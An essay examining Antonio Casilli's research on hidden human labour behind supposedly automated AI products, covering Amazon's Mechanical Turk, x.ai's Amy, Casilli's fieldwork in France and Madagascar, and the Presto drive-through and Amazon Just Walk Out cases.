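# Antonio Casilli on "artificial artificial intelligence" and faked automation

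## The Mechanical Turk and Amazon's slogan, 1770 to 2018

Antonio Casilli, a sociology professor at the French engineering school Télécom Paris, studies the work people do for and through digital platforms. He argues that artificial intelligence depends on a large, badly paid and mostly unseen workforce, and that people do part of the job by hand in some products that companies sell as automatic. His main book on the subject came out in French in 2019 as *En attendant les robots* and in an updated English edition in 2025 as *Waiting for Robots: The Hired Hands of Automation*.

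A passage in the book, which Martin Gibert quotes in his 2020 review for La Vie des idées, reduces automation to a façade, where an engineer boasts about the machine, and a backroom, where workers wear themselves out on tiny tasks. Amazon had already used a similar image in 2005, when it launched an online marketplace for small human tasks, named it Mechanical Turk after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man inside, and advertised it as "artificial artificial intelligence".

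### The chess automaton

In 1770 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled his chess player, a life-size wooden figure in a turban and an ermine-trimmed robe, sitting at a cabinet with a chessboard on top. It toured Europe and America and played Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon Bonaparte, among others. Jathan Sadowski recounts in *Potemkin AI* (2018), an essay for the online magazine Real Life, that von Kempelen opened the cabinet before every exhibition to prove there was no trick, and always maintained that the figure played by itself.

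The clockwork behind the doors was there for show. A human player hid in a chamber beneath the board and worked by candlelight, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*. Historians of the machine explain that his seat slid, so he could move away from each door before it opened. Magnets in the chessmen pulled on small pieces of metal under the board, which let him follow his opponent's moves, and he used levers to guide the figure's arm in reply. Many spectators suspected something like this, but the tours continued.

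### How Mechanical Turk worked

Thousands of merchants were loading data about millions of products into Amazon's catalogue, and the entries were full of contradictions, gaps and duplicates. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told the New York Times that no algorithm could remove all the duplicates. So the company built a website where people looked at product pages and earned a few cents for each duplicate they correctly identified, as Pontin (2007) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, With Help From the Humans*. Amazon engineer Venky Harinarayan had devised the method, which worked so well internally that Bezos decided to sell it to other businesses, according to IEEE Spectrum.

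Two Amazon employees, Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, described the system in 2006 in the magazine ACM Queue. Amazon had other jobs of the same kind, such as deciding whether the Japanese text on a scanned book page ran down or across, and choosing the best street photograph of a shop from a few that software had shortlisted. Millions of units of work might arrive one day and a quite different sort the next, and no company can hire and dismiss staff that quickly. Amazon solved its staffing problem by paying a crowd of strangers piece rates.

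Barr and Cabrera's running example is a program that has to determine whether a picture contains a dog. The developer, whom Amazon called the requester, writes the question as a web form, sets a price of one cent or more, and deposits enough to cover all the answers plus Amazon's 10 percent fee. The requester's software then sends the picture and question to Amazon, which posts them on the Mechanical Turk website as a "human intelligence task", or HIT. A worker browsing the site accepts the task, looks at the picture and clicks an answer. The requester's program periodically checks for finished work and collects the answer. Once the requester approves it, Amazon pays the worker.

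Because one worker's answer might be wrong, a requester could ask for five. The system never assigned the same task to a worker twice, so the five answers came from five people, and the requester could accept whatever three of them agreed on. At five cents an answer, a yes-or-no question about one picture would cost 27.5 cents, including 2.5 cents for Amazon. For harder work, a requester could post a second task to check the first. For example, one worker could translate a text from French and another could judge the translation.

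The requester's program used Mechanical Turk much as it would use a remote procedure call, in which one program has another computer run a function and send back the result. It sent a request and received an answer in a fixed format. Image-recognition software, had it been good enough in 2005, could have returned the same "yes". The slogan "artificial artificial intelligence" repeats the adjective because the people on Mechanical Turk were imitating software that itself imitates human judgement.

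Barr and Cabrera openly acknowledged the resemblance to von Kempelen's cabinet. They wrote in ACM Queue that their service has "a mechanical front to conceal, or abstract, the human processing power" inside it. Concealing is very different from abstracting, which programmers do routinely, as when they call a function that sorts a list without knowing how the sorting works. With respect to the requesters, "abstract" is the fair word, because Amazon was offering them human labour. Unlike von Kempelen, Amazon did not lie to its customers about who did the work.

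The people who could be misled were those using apps whose makers relied on Mechanical Turk. Expensify's software, for example, was meant to read receipts and fill in expense forms automatically. The Next Web's *How bad AI marketing led humans to take on robots' jobs* (2018) reports that the company admitted in 2017 to having used Mechanical Turk workers for a task its algorithms were supposedly performing. Users submitted documents that included receipts and benefit claims.

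Gibert's review describes the workers as people at home who never meet, do not know their customers and have no organisation. This slightly understates their contact with one another. Three weeks after the launch, Barr was already listing their blogs and forums, including Turker Nation, in AWS's *Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, and the verb "turking" was in use. But the forums were not a union, and they did nothing to make the workers visible to the people using the finished product.

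### Who said "artificial artificial intelligence" first

The earliest known use of "artificial artificial intelligence" is in *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk*, the launch notice that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, published on 2 November 2005. The notice points out that people still beat the most powerful computers at identifying objects in photographs. It then reverses the usual roles of person and computer, so that a program requests a task and a human returns the result, and offers developers a way to build "Artificial Artificial Intelligence directly into their processing".

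The phrase appeared in the press within two days, in Bolt's (2005) report for the Seattle Post-Intelligencer, *Amazon creates Mechanical Turk AI program that asks humans for help*. By 21 November, the programmer Ned Batchelder had noted on his blog that the service used it as a subtitle. Cabrera used it in front of a room of developers in San Diego the following March, according to MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* (2006).

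Bezos's explanation of the slogan appears in Pontin's article of March 2007, almost seventeen months after the launch. Normally, he said, a person asks a computer to do something. With Mechanical Turk the request goes the other way: when a program reaches a step that people manage easily but software handles very badly, "it calls a human". Later writers, including Scientific American, credit him personally with coining the phrase. They may be right, but the phrase can be traced in writing only to his company.

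### x.ai's assistant Amy

Mechanical Turk's customers knew they were buying human work. This was much less clear to users of x.ai, a New York start-up unrelated to Elon Musk's later company xAI. x.ai's product was a scheduling assistant called Amy. When a user copied Amy into an email, Amy wrote to the other people involved and settled a time for the meeting.

In June 2015 MIT Technology Review's *Is Now a Good Time to Meet Your New Virtual Assistant?* described Amy as "a software agent that exists somewhere in the cloud". The reviewer, who tried the service, had needed a couple of emails to realise that Amy was not the founder's human assistant. When the reviewer asked Amy to remind a colleague to bring his laptop, a polite refusal arrived a few minutes later. The article does not mention staff reading the messages. It does report that the founder, Dennis Mortensen, was not sure the problem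 was solvable at all. The company's home page, however, likened Amy's scheduling to magic. Brett Scott complained about this on the mailing list nettime in May 2016, objecting that the page left out the people behind Amy, by whom he meant well-paid machine-learning engineers.

Amy also had human trainers at x.ai, who were reviewing almost all inbound emails, according to Scientific American's summary of a 2016 Bloomberg story. Bloomberg suggested that venture capital may have given start-ups, including x.ai, a reason to present ordinary work as cutting-edge technology.

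x.ai described the trainers' job more narrowly. Liying Wang, who ran AI training there, explained it in an interview with one of the company's investors (Mulay, *What's in a role*). When the software had low confidence in its reading of an email, it sent a trainer a small labelling task and learned from the label. Wang said that people never decided how Amy would respond and took no part in the scheduling.

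Both accounts can be true. If the software was unsure about some phrase in most emails, people would have seen most emails even though software composed every reply. An undated Leveling Up interview with Mortensen puts the staff at 101 data labellers and 53 engineers, which fits this explanation. In August 2018, The Next Web found that workers in a secured building in Manila were still monitoring and correcting the software. One of their harder jobs was to work out which times people meant when they proposed a meeting. This partly conflicts with the claim that nobody took part in scheduling, since deciding what "late next week" means partly determines when the meeting takes place.

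The x.ai case is decent evidence that a product could need far more human labour than its public presentation suggested, but weaker evidence that people were posing as the software. In the terms Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) later proposed, the trainers were preparing and verifying the AI, and impersonation is a separate category. The company did not keep the trainers secret, since the head of the team gave interviews about them, but a user who read only the home page would not have guessed that a stranger might open their email.

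### Fauxtomation, Potemkin AI, heteromation and ghost work

Developers have long tested designs by having a person stand in for unfinished software, a respectable practice known as the Wizard of Oz technique. IAPP's *The ethical and legal ramifications of using pseudo-AI* describes it as common in prototyping, and argues that the trouble starts when the prototype reaches the public and workers begin reading the receipts and emails of people who don't know the workers are there. Fraud in the plain sense further requires someone to make a knowingly false statement in order to gain something. The terms critics coined for hidden labour mostly cover cases where such a lie is absent or hard to prove.

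The writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor introduced the word "fauxtomation" in her 2018 essay *The Automation Charade*. Taylor partly blames the public, whose lack of curiosity about everyday services leads it to give automation "more credit than it's actually due". On this account, people can form a false belief without being told anything false. Taylor also writes that fauxtomation is by definition meant to disguise the work, which brings it closer to deceit. Later writers have used the word loosely. Pendergrast, in *Performing Automation*, explains it as overblown claims that obscure or devalue what humans do. Real Life's *Plausible Disavowal* stretches it to include some French students who hid their own labour by letting an algorithm take the credit for their art.

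Sadowski's term "Potemkin AI" refers to the sham villages that Prince Potemkin is supposed to have put up to impress Catherine the Great. Of the four terms, it is the closest to an accusation of fraud, because it describes services that supposedly run on sophisticated software but actually rely on people. But the company may honestly expect the software to catch up. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some firms seem to regard the humans inside the machine as an interim step. That step can last a long time. Facebook began testing an assistant called M in 2015, with operators standing by to intervene, and shut it down in 2018 without saying whether M had ever worked without them, as The Next Web notes.

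"Heteromation" is the oldest of the four terms and has the least to do with deception. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, who study computing and society, introduced it in 2014 for systems that leave essential work to people and pay them little or nothing for it. The term covers ordinary social media users, who know they are doing the work, because Ekbia and Nardi's complaint is about who keeps the money it brings in.

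The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri titled their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, and Gibert says it points in the same direction as Casilli's. Ghost work is piecework that people receive through software and that leaves them invisible to whoever uses the result. A requester on Mechanical Turk would still be buying ghost work even if every page stated that humans had labelled the pictures. The notes to *Potemkin AI* (2021), an episode of Sadowski's podcast This Machine Kills, treat "Potemkin AI", "fauxtomation" and "ghost work" as interchangeable names for one critical concept. That is convenient for a critic of the industry, but it groups openly purchased labour with the deception of von Kempelen's cabinet.

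## Casilli's argument and fieldwork, 2019 to 2023

*En attendant les robots* opens with a clear case of faked automation. In the Spanish edition, *Esperando a los robots*, Casilli recounts a 2017 interview with a business-school graduate he calls Simon, who had joined a French start-up as an intern in 2016. The start-up, which Casilli calls SuggEst, had an app that offered luxury goods to footballers, actresses and politicians. Its website claimed that it used machine learning to guess what they would like. Software supposedly collected and analysed their social media traces, then suggested a product.

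Three days into his internship at SuggEst, Simon asked why the company employed no AI engineer or data scientist. One of the founders admitted that the technology had never existed. When someone used the app, the platform sent that person's name to freelancers in Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar. They searched social media and web archives by hand, sometimes created fake profiles to follow the person, and sent a file of preferences back to France. The interns worked on these files too, and Simon spent some afternoons doing the work the AI was supposed to do.

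Casilli argues that as long as click workers cost less than a team of engineers, the start-up has no economic reason to build the AI it claims to have built already. One founder conceded that launching the AI would be ideal, but said customers were asking for so much that it was better to improve the platform the subcontractor's workers used. If Simon's account is accurate, this is faked automation in the full sense, because the founders knew their description of the product was false. But the account comes from one intern and uses a false name for the company, so outsiders can't check it.

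### The argument of the book

Casilli asks whether SuggEst is an isolated case of "AI washing" or a sign of a wider habit of hiding human work behind claims of automation. His answer extends well beyond deceptive start-ups to "digital labor", which he defines as work that platforms have cut into small tasks and turned into data. Uber drivers and paid micro-workers do this work, as do ordinary Facebook users, whose photos and clicks help train the company's systems. Besson's (2021) review, which shares the book's title, *En attendant les robots. Enquête sur le travail du clic*, quotes the central claim that people now work for machines by accompanying, imitating and training them. On this view, automation changes work but does not abolish it.

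Casilli writes that Amazon and Facebook openly call their AI "human powered" and use this as a selling point, so he does not treat Amazon's slogan as a confession of fraud. In a passage Besson quotes, he objects that the arrangement devalues the work by cutting it into micro-tasks whose final purpose is largely unclear to the people involved. The picture of the boasting engineer and the workers in the back room comes two pages earlier and is best read in the same way, since the workers would still be badly paid even if the engineer were honest about them. Casilli still seems to enjoy the joke. The heading above Simon's story shortens "artificial intelligence of Antananarivo" to IAA, which would also be the Spanish initials of "artificial artificial intelligence".

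The book also contains the first statement of structural dependence, the thesis that AI will always need human labour. One version, in the introduction, is that some data tasks cannot be automated because automation requires them. This doesn't follow, because a machine can perform a task that automation requires, as when factories use machine tools to make machine tools.

Casilli makes a better argument near the end, where he calls truly autonomous intelligent systems a "logical impossibility". Human intelligence keeps changing as people take up new practices, so an artificial copy of it needs perpetual updates, which he thinks only humans can provide. The premise is reasonable, since a voice assistant will not recognise a singer who became famous after its training. But it establishes a lasting need for fresh data about people, and people produce plenty of that without anyone hiring them.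 Casilli can reply that they are then doing digital labor for free, but this makes his thesis a much weaker claim about hidden workers, because it would remain true even if every paid micro-worker lost their job.

Besson, a management scholar at Lille, admires the book's learning but objects that an accumulation of examples is not a proof. Besson also faults Casilli for concentrating on platforms and neglecting ordinary companies, which still account for most employment and are also adopting digital tools. In an interview in *Platform Labor* (Casilli and Chen 2022), Casilli said his more theoretical books can be read as research designs, setting out hypotheses that he means to test in the following years. On that reading, the book is a starting point, and the evidence has to come from the fieldwork.

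### Preparation, verification and impersonation

In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) sort the human work behind AI by its function in the system. They expected to find people who produce training data, and added two more categories after their interviews turned up work that did not fit.

AI preparation is the production and labelling of data before training. Workers on Foule Factory, a French micro-work platform, read sentences aloud or recorded five ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather. Others marked where the names and addresses had stood in CVs, or tagged the ground in photographs of tracks as pebbles, road or sand. Some of them thought the track pictures were for a video game and others for a census of racetracks. An unemployed 25-year-old, D., had to circle tomatoes in pictures of salads and could not see why: "I think everyone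 knows what a tomato is, I hope". (Casilli, in *Automation, fauxtomation, and the future of work*, the slides of a 2022 lecture, gives nearly the same words to a 45-year-old called T., so one of the attributions must be wrong.)

In AI verification, people check and correct a system's output after it is on the market. J., a transcriber, spent six months working on the French version of a large technology company's voice assistant. She listened to users' recordings, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, compared them with the software's transcriptions and fixed the mistakes. According to the lecture slides, she checked 120 to 170 recordings an hour, or one every 21 to 30 seconds. Three African workers did similar checks for French clients, correcting text that software had extracted from scanned documents.

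AI impersonation is human work done in place of all or part of an algorithm. The word "impersonation" suggests that a customer is deceived, and a case counts as faked automation only if one is. Tubaro and colleagues define impersonation more broadly, saying that it "is not just about fraud". They include Mechanical Turk, while acknowledging that Amazon was always open about it. Their examples range from an outright sham, a travel-recommendation start-up that did no machine learning and sent all its work to Madagascar, to Julie Desk, a French email scheduling assistant much like x.ai's Amy. Julie Desk's founders answered every request themselves for eight months to learn what the software would have to do, and then had it written.

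A single request, such as asking a phone to book a table for two on Friday, can involve all three kinds of work. The preparation happened before the assistant went on sale, when micro-workers recorded many ways of asking for a table, in different accents and with background noise, and others labelled what each speaker wanted. The assistant now recognises the request and has to ring the restaurant. If the software can't handle the conversation, a person makes the call instead, which is impersonation. Google Duplex, which books restaurants, worked this way. As of May 2019, people placed up to 25 percent of its calls, according to a New York Times report that Tubaro and colleagues cite.

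Later, a transcriber like J. may play back the original request, find that the software heard "ten" where the user said "two", correct the text and tag the noise of the passing lorry that caused the mistake. This is verification, but it also serves as preparation for later requests if the company then trains the assistant on the corrected example. The example combines two products, but it shows why the categories matter, since only the person who rings the restaurant is doing the job that the customer thinks the machine is doing.

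### What the fieldwork can establish

The team worked in France in 2017 and 2018. It listed micro-work platforms using industry reports, newspapers and the platforms' own websites and press kits, then checked the list against three in-depth interviews with clients and platform owners. To reach workers, it posted a 25-minute questionnaire on Foule Factory as a paid task and collected 908 complete responses. The 2020 paper uses only one open question, which asked people to describe the last task they had done. The researchers also invited 72 of the respondents to follow-up interviews and spoke to 14 French workers on international platforms, in addition to the three African workers. A trade union and a service of the French prime minister's office helped fund the project, and Foule Factory gave logistical support.

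The 908 responses Casilli's team collected probably came from a large share of the people actually working on Foule Factory. Barraud de Lagerie, Gros and Sigalo Santos (2023), in *De la foule à la première ligne*, ran their own questionnaire there in July 2018. The platform advertised 50,000 registered workers, yet it took 63 days to get 1,006 answers, and the researchers believe they reached most of the people active in that period. The responses to Casilli's team are good evidence that people in France were recording, labelling and sorting data for AI, and of what the tasks were like.

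They are very poor evidence about impersonation. Foule Factory admitted only French nationals living in France, whereas the shams that Tubaro and colleagues heard about relied on workers in Madagascar. Tubaro and colleagues also concede that micro-workers often don't know what a task is for, which makes it hard for them to judge whether an AI is genuine. The testimony about impersonation comes from other people. K., a Parisian founder, accused his competitors of outsourcing everything and joked that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence". He may well have been right, but he had a commercial interest in saying so. S., the intern who described the travel start-up, was angry that he had learned no machine learning there. S. and Casilli's Simon were both interns at a company that sold luxury recommendations and sent the work to Madagascar, so they are probably the same person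 with the details altered, and their accounts should be counted as one case.

The only figure in the paper that looks like a rate of faked automation comes from the investment firm MMC Ventures, which reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe in 2019 and found evidence of AI matching the company's pitch in about 60 percent. Newspapers reported that the other 40 percent did not do AI. Even if that is true, a company without AI may be running ordinary software and calling it AI. Nothing in the study shows how many companies secretly had people doing the work.

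The size of the workforce is also easy to overstate. In *How many people microwork in France?*, Le Ludec, Tubaro and Casilli (2019) put the number at more than 250,000, but as Barraud de Lagerie and colleagues point out, this counts everyone who had signed up. About 15,000 of them logged in at least once a week. Estimates put the number of registered workers worldwide at more than 200 million, but only 4 percent of them had worked in the month before the survey.

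### Is the dependence permanent?

In June 2019, Gibert asked in *Cannibale machine*, the French original of his review, what would become of Casilli's model if unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled data, were to develop. The 2020 paper offers an answer in its argument for structural dependence, which starts with data preparation. Companies keep needing new data because conditions change, and clients order harder labels as software becomes able to produce the easy ones. By 2020, computers could tell a dog from another animal quite well, and demand had moved to semantic segmentation, in which a worker assigns every pixel of an image to an object. Segmenting an image cost a few dollars, compared with one or two cents for categorising it.

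Casilli and his co-authors argue that even if unsupervised learning reduced the amount of labelling, someone would still have to check the results, because every kind of algorithm makes mistakes. Verification would therefore outlast preparation. Workers impersonate algorithms when the algorithms fail, but also for an economic reason that technical progress does not remove: people in low-wage countries may do a task for less than it costs to automate.

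The reply to Gibert shows that people supply more than labelled training data, but not that checking must remain human work, or how much of it there will be. Human checking would count as "structural" whether one person checked every tenth answer or every ten-millionth. Casilli and his co-authors describe tools that learn from a worker's labels and apply them to the rest of a dataset, so some of the work was already being automated. They cite a forecast that the market for data preparation would grow from $500 million in 2018 to $1.2 billion by 2023, but the market could grow even if each product needed much less human labour.

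They also attach conditions that later summaries of the thesis tend to omit, which make their conclusion much more cautious than a claim of "logical impossibility". The conclusion holds only while AI relies on statistical learning from data and investors keep paying for it. A new approach to AI or a collapse in funding could greatly reduce the demand for workers. Human labour could also remain necessary without micro-work platforms, since some vendors hire employees instead.

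The paper's examples of impersonation mostly look like stopgaps. Julie Desk's founders did the job by hand until they had software, and Google's use of human callers was, in the authors' words, "a way to gradually train the assistant". Yet the authors deny that impersonation is merely temporary and conclude that it is "systemic and will always be present to some degree". Both can be true if new products keep needing human stand-ins as older products outgrow them. But that is a forecast about the whole industry, and a classification of tasks cannot support it. The argument from cheap labour is stronger, because it explains why a company like SuggEst might never automate. How long labour stays cheaper than automation depends on wages and the price of software, and the study did not measure either over time.

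People in the business described faked automation as a temporary measure. K. is more forgiving of other start-ups in the lecture slides than in the paper. He says they are making "a bet on the future" by creating their own data by hand and hoping to automate the process one day. A few slides later, Casilli himself concludes that fauxtomation is "not a bug of AI" but a feature.

### When checking is not faking

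J.'s work on the voice assistant can be described as ordinary quality control, like weighing loaves at a bakery. If that description is right, a large part of the human labour in Casilli's account has nothing to do with deception.

Tubaro and colleagues largely accept this. They made verification a separate category because J. "was not replacing a failing algorithm", and the assistant she checked was already working. They criticise the lack of disclosure about her work. Users did not know that a stranger might hear them, and J. deplored the leaks of private information. Tubaro and colleagues suspect that platforms keep quiet partly because customers might feel deceived if they learned that a supposedly automatic service was partly done by hand. These are serious complaints, but the first is about privacy, and a company can wrong its users by secretly listening to them even when its software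 answers every request unaided.

Cases are harder to classify when people correct the output before it reaches the customer, and the authors admit that the line between verification and impersonation is fuzzy. Their best example is Julie Desk. By 2016 its software handled 80 percent of the work correctly and people corrected the other 20 percent, but an operator still had to approve every reply before it went out. The authors use the company to illustrate both categories and offer no rule for deciding between them.

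A charge of faked automation requires that a service depend on people and that its customers be led to believe it doesn't. Human verification alone doesn't establish either point. A workable test of dependence is to ask what customers would receive if the checkers stayed at home. J.'s users would have got the same answers that day, though the assistant would have improved more slowly. Julie Desk's customers would have received nothing, or, if the company had skipped the approval step, wrong replies about a fifth of the time. So Julie Desk was not selling a fully automatic service, however good its software was. But it was hardly hiding this, since the figures come from its own blog.

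### Paris and Antananarivo, 2021 to 2023

The later fieldwork was much larger and traced data work from Paris to Madagascar. Two members of the team described it in *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*, published in The Conversation. Starting in March 2021, they interviewed 30 founders and employees at 22 Parisian AI firms and found that most of the data work went to Malagasy contractors. They then interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten companies in Madagascar and surveyed 296 data workers, most of whom earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. Supervisors earned eight to ten times as much.

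This confirms that a real industry lay behind K.'s joke about Madagascar, but it corrects the book's picture of the workers. The book describes people paid a few cents per click, often without a contract, whereas the workers with formal jobs in Madagascar were generally permanent staff. The tasks in the article, such as outlining people in camera images and correcting the output of invoice software, are preparation and verification. In *The problem with annotation. Human labour and outsourcing between France and Madagascar*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) traced the production of two systems, one for shop checkouts and one for spotting shoplifters, and concluded that commercial AI moves labour to poorer countries instead of eliminating service jobs. This conclusion is about where the work is done and does not depend on whether customers know about it.

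By April 2023, ChatGPT had renewed predictions that machines would soon replace human workers. In an interview that IHU Unisinos (2023) published in Portuguese that month, Casilli repeated his 2019 argument that such tools depend on people who work for little or nothing. According to The Conversation's article, Time had provided new evidence in January, when it revealed that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for helping to keep discriminatory content out of ChatGPT's training data. These workers helped prepare the model, but the software produced the answers that users read.

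## Presto's drive-throughs and Amazon's Just Walk Out stores, 2023 and 2024

In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the Californian company Presto Automation told investors that its voice-ordering system for drive-through restaurants eliminated "human order taking". During those months, people abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, were entering every order that Presto's own software handled. Presto's claims and corrections are on the public record because its shares traded on the Nasdaq, whereas outsiders could not check the story of SuggEst, the anonymous start-up Casilli describes.

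### How Presto took an order

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors, gives the fullest account of the system in its order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). A driver spoke into the microphone, and Presto's software converted the speech to text. An agent abroad read the text and entered the order into the restaurant's system. The software then turned a confirmation into audio and played it to the driver.

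Presto began installing this version in September 2022, and it could not process any order without the agent. In June 2023 the company started testing a better version at a few restaurants. It could finish some orders alone, but agents still entered about 70 percent of orders. Presto's largest voice customer used a different system, which Presto licensed from Hi Auto and sold under the Presto name. Presto's executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's software too, but they did not know in detail how much.

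Presto disclosed its use of agents in stages, after learning that the SEC was investigating. It first mentioned off-site agents who "enter, review, validate and correct orders" in its annual report of October 2023. On 17 November it said that more than 70 percent of orders needed them. Bloomberg reported the figure in December, in a story that The Star also ran as *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023). On 14 December, Presto explained that the 70 percent applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that every order needed agents at the large majority, which still had the original version.

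As late as August 2023, Presto also advertised that its system took over 95 percent of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*. The SEC found that the company counted only interventions by restaurant staff in its "non-intervention" rates and left out the agents abroad. Even on that measure, the true average was 85 percent. At a typical restaurant with the original version, agents abroad entered every order, and restaurant staff also had to step in for about 15 of every 100.

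Executives knew about the problem. In January 2023 one of them objected that Presto was quoting its 95 percent figure to investors while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". This was a slight exaggeration, since the software did transcribe the speech, but the transcript was of no use until somebody typed in the order.

The SEC concluded that Presto's statements were false or misleading and ordered the company to commit no further violations. Perera reported in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product* (2025) that Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no penalty. The provision on untrue statements requires only negligence, so the SEC did not need to show that anyone meant to deceive. By the time of the settlement, Nasdaq had delisted Presto's shares and a group of investors had bought its assets. They renamed the business Presto Phoenix and kept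 the voice product, according to Mira's *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (2025).

The order protects investors and leaves open what Presto's customers, the restaurant chains, knew. One message suggests that they may have been uninformed too. In October 2022 a senior executive warned colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. Presto is therefore a well-documented case of faked automation where investors are concerned, but a less certain one for customers.

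### Casilli's post of 9 March 2024

Casilli discussed the case on his blog on 9 March 2024, in a post arguing that automation is a "capitalist scare tactic". He credits the technology site The Verge with uncovering the 70 percent figure, although it came from Presto's own filing. He does not mention the correction of 14 December, which would have supported his argument.

In the scare tactic Casilli describes, companies threaten to automate so that workers will not ask for more. He has long argued this. Ciccarelli (2020) headlined an interview with him in the Italian newspaper Il manifesto with the claim that the replacement of people by robots is a lie that has served as a threat against workers since the nineteenth century. In the 2024 post, Casilli gives the example of California, where he says fast-food chains used AI as a deterrent while their workers campaigned for better pay. He names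 no chain that did this and quotes no threat.

Casilli asks whether robot drive-throughs are a façade to keep unions in check. Bloomberg's report gives this idea some support, since it describes Presto pitching its chatbot to a restaurant industry "desperate to combat rising wages". But buying a machine in the hope of saving on wages is different from using it to bluff workers. Presto's clients were really installing the system, and the company planned to triple its sites to 1,200 in 2024. On the SEC's evidence, Presto's façade was meant for the stock market, where it wanted to look like a technology company with great prospects. Workers may have believed the same advertising and lowered their demands, but Casilli's post has no evidence that they did.

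His claim that AI replaces workers with other, worse-paid workers is better supported. Presto did move order-taking from American restaurants to the Philippines and India, where wages are far lower, although neither Casilli nor the SEC reports what the agents earned. It is less clear that anyone in America lost a job. Entrepreneur reported that Presto told its clients the system would free their staff to prepare food.

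Casilli next writes that for each job supposedly lost to AI "three more emerge": one to prepare the data and algorithms, one to verify that the AI works, and one to impersonate it when it fails. He cites his 2020 paper with Tubaro and Coville, but it cannot support this claim because it sorts work by function and never counts the jobs in any workplace before and after automation.

A Presto agent who read a garbled transcript, worked out what the driver wanted and typed it in was both verifying the software's work and impersonating the software. If Presto also trained its software on the result, the agent was preparing data too, and one job would cover all three functions. The work might even amount to less than one job per restaurant, because an agent has nothing to do while no one is ordering and could in principle cover several restaurants. To show that AI creates more jobs than it displaces,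 Casilli would have to compare the hours that staff spent taking orders before the installation with the hours that agents, trainers and engineers worked after it. He gives neither figure.

Casilli is wrong to blame upselling, even partly, for a failure rate of "up to 70%" in drive-through AI. He links to an April 2023 conference talk that presents upselling, or persuading customers to buy something bigger or more expensive, as one of the technology's main sources of value, which is credible. But he also claims that the machine stops working when a customer refuses the larger milkshake, and that this helps explain the 70 percent. Earlier in the same post, he correctly describes the 70 percent as orders that off-site workers completed, which means those customers still got their food.

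Upselling also can't explain why Presto needed the agents. Presto designed the original version to require an agent for every order, including those from drivers who accepted the extra fries. Casilli's only evidence of a machine breaking down is a clip from a customer who says he "broke" the system at a Checkers restaurant. Restaurant staff had to step in on 15 percent of orders, which is a better indication of problems at the drive-through. A study by the firm Intouch Insight, which Entrepreneur cites, found that up to 14 percent of all drive-through orders in 2023 were inaccurate. The two figures measure different things, but both are far below 70 percent.

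At the end of the post, Casilli accuses Presto's officers of lying in a July 2023 Bloomberg video when they spoke of "not having to intervene in 70% of orders". He was largely right, and he wrote this ten months before the SEC's order. The statement was false if it counted interventions by the agents abroad. If the officers meant only restaurant staff, it may have been true but would still have misled viewers in the way the SEC later described.

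### How Just Walk Out builds a bill

Less than a month after Casilli's post, many people online concluded that Amazon had been doing the same thing in its shops. Amazon had opened its first Go convenience store to the public in Seattle in 2018. Customers took what they wanted and left without passing a till, and Amazon charged them afterwards. It later installed the system, called Just Walk Out, in its larger Fresh grocery stores. In early April 2024 it announced it was removing the system from 28 Fresh stores and two Whole Foods shops in the United States.

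Amazon (2023) explained how the system works in a promotional article. The shopper presents a credit card or a palm at the entry gate, and the software links the payment method to a temporary code that represents them during the visit. Ceiling cameras track each shopper's location and hand positions. When a shopper takes a can of soda from the shelf, a model identifies it and adds it to a virtual cart, then removes it if the shopper puts it back. Small items such as chewing gum or lipstick are hard to detect on camera, so weight sensors in the shelf detect when something has been taken, and the software combines the two signals. When the shopper leaves, they are billed for the items in the virtual cart.

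Amazon trained the models partly on millions of artificial images and clips to expose them to rare situations, such as unusual lighting or a dense crowd. The article mentions no human reviewers. It quotes an Amazon scientist who says that to anyone unfamiliar with the technology, "it feels like magic".

Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president who helped invent Just Walk Out, described the work its staff do in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. Staff label recorded video, marking who took what, to train the models. When the software's confidence falls below a threshold, a person may check the purchase. Staff also review a sample of sessions that came close to the threshold, because a system "can't audit itself". Some of this checking happens before the customer gets a receipt.

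Fortune (2024) reported that shoppers received their receipts between a few minutes and a few hours after leaving. That was enough time for a person to review the recording, but it doesn't prove that anyone did, because slow software would cause the same delay.

### Seven hundred reviews for a thousand sales

The figures that caused the uproar came from Theo Wayt's investigation *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*, which The Information, a technology news site, had published almost a year earlier, in May 2023. Wayt found that the team was struggling to control costs and to interest other big retailers. He also reported that in mid-2022 more than 1,000 people in India were working on the system. Their jobs included labelling images and videos and double-checking some transactions.

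According to the investigation, the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, while Amazon's target was 20 to 50, as summarized in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The workload was about 14 times the upper end of that target.

The popular claim that people reviewed 70 percent of sales assumes that each review concerned a different sale. If so, software alone handled 300 of every 1,000 sales, when Amazon had wanted it to handle at least 950. But a large grocery shop could have needed several reviews, in which case people looked at fewer than 700 of the sales. The figure is also weakly supported, because it came from a single anonymous source who had worked on the technology and who put the number of reviews at "as many as" 700, according to Scientific American.

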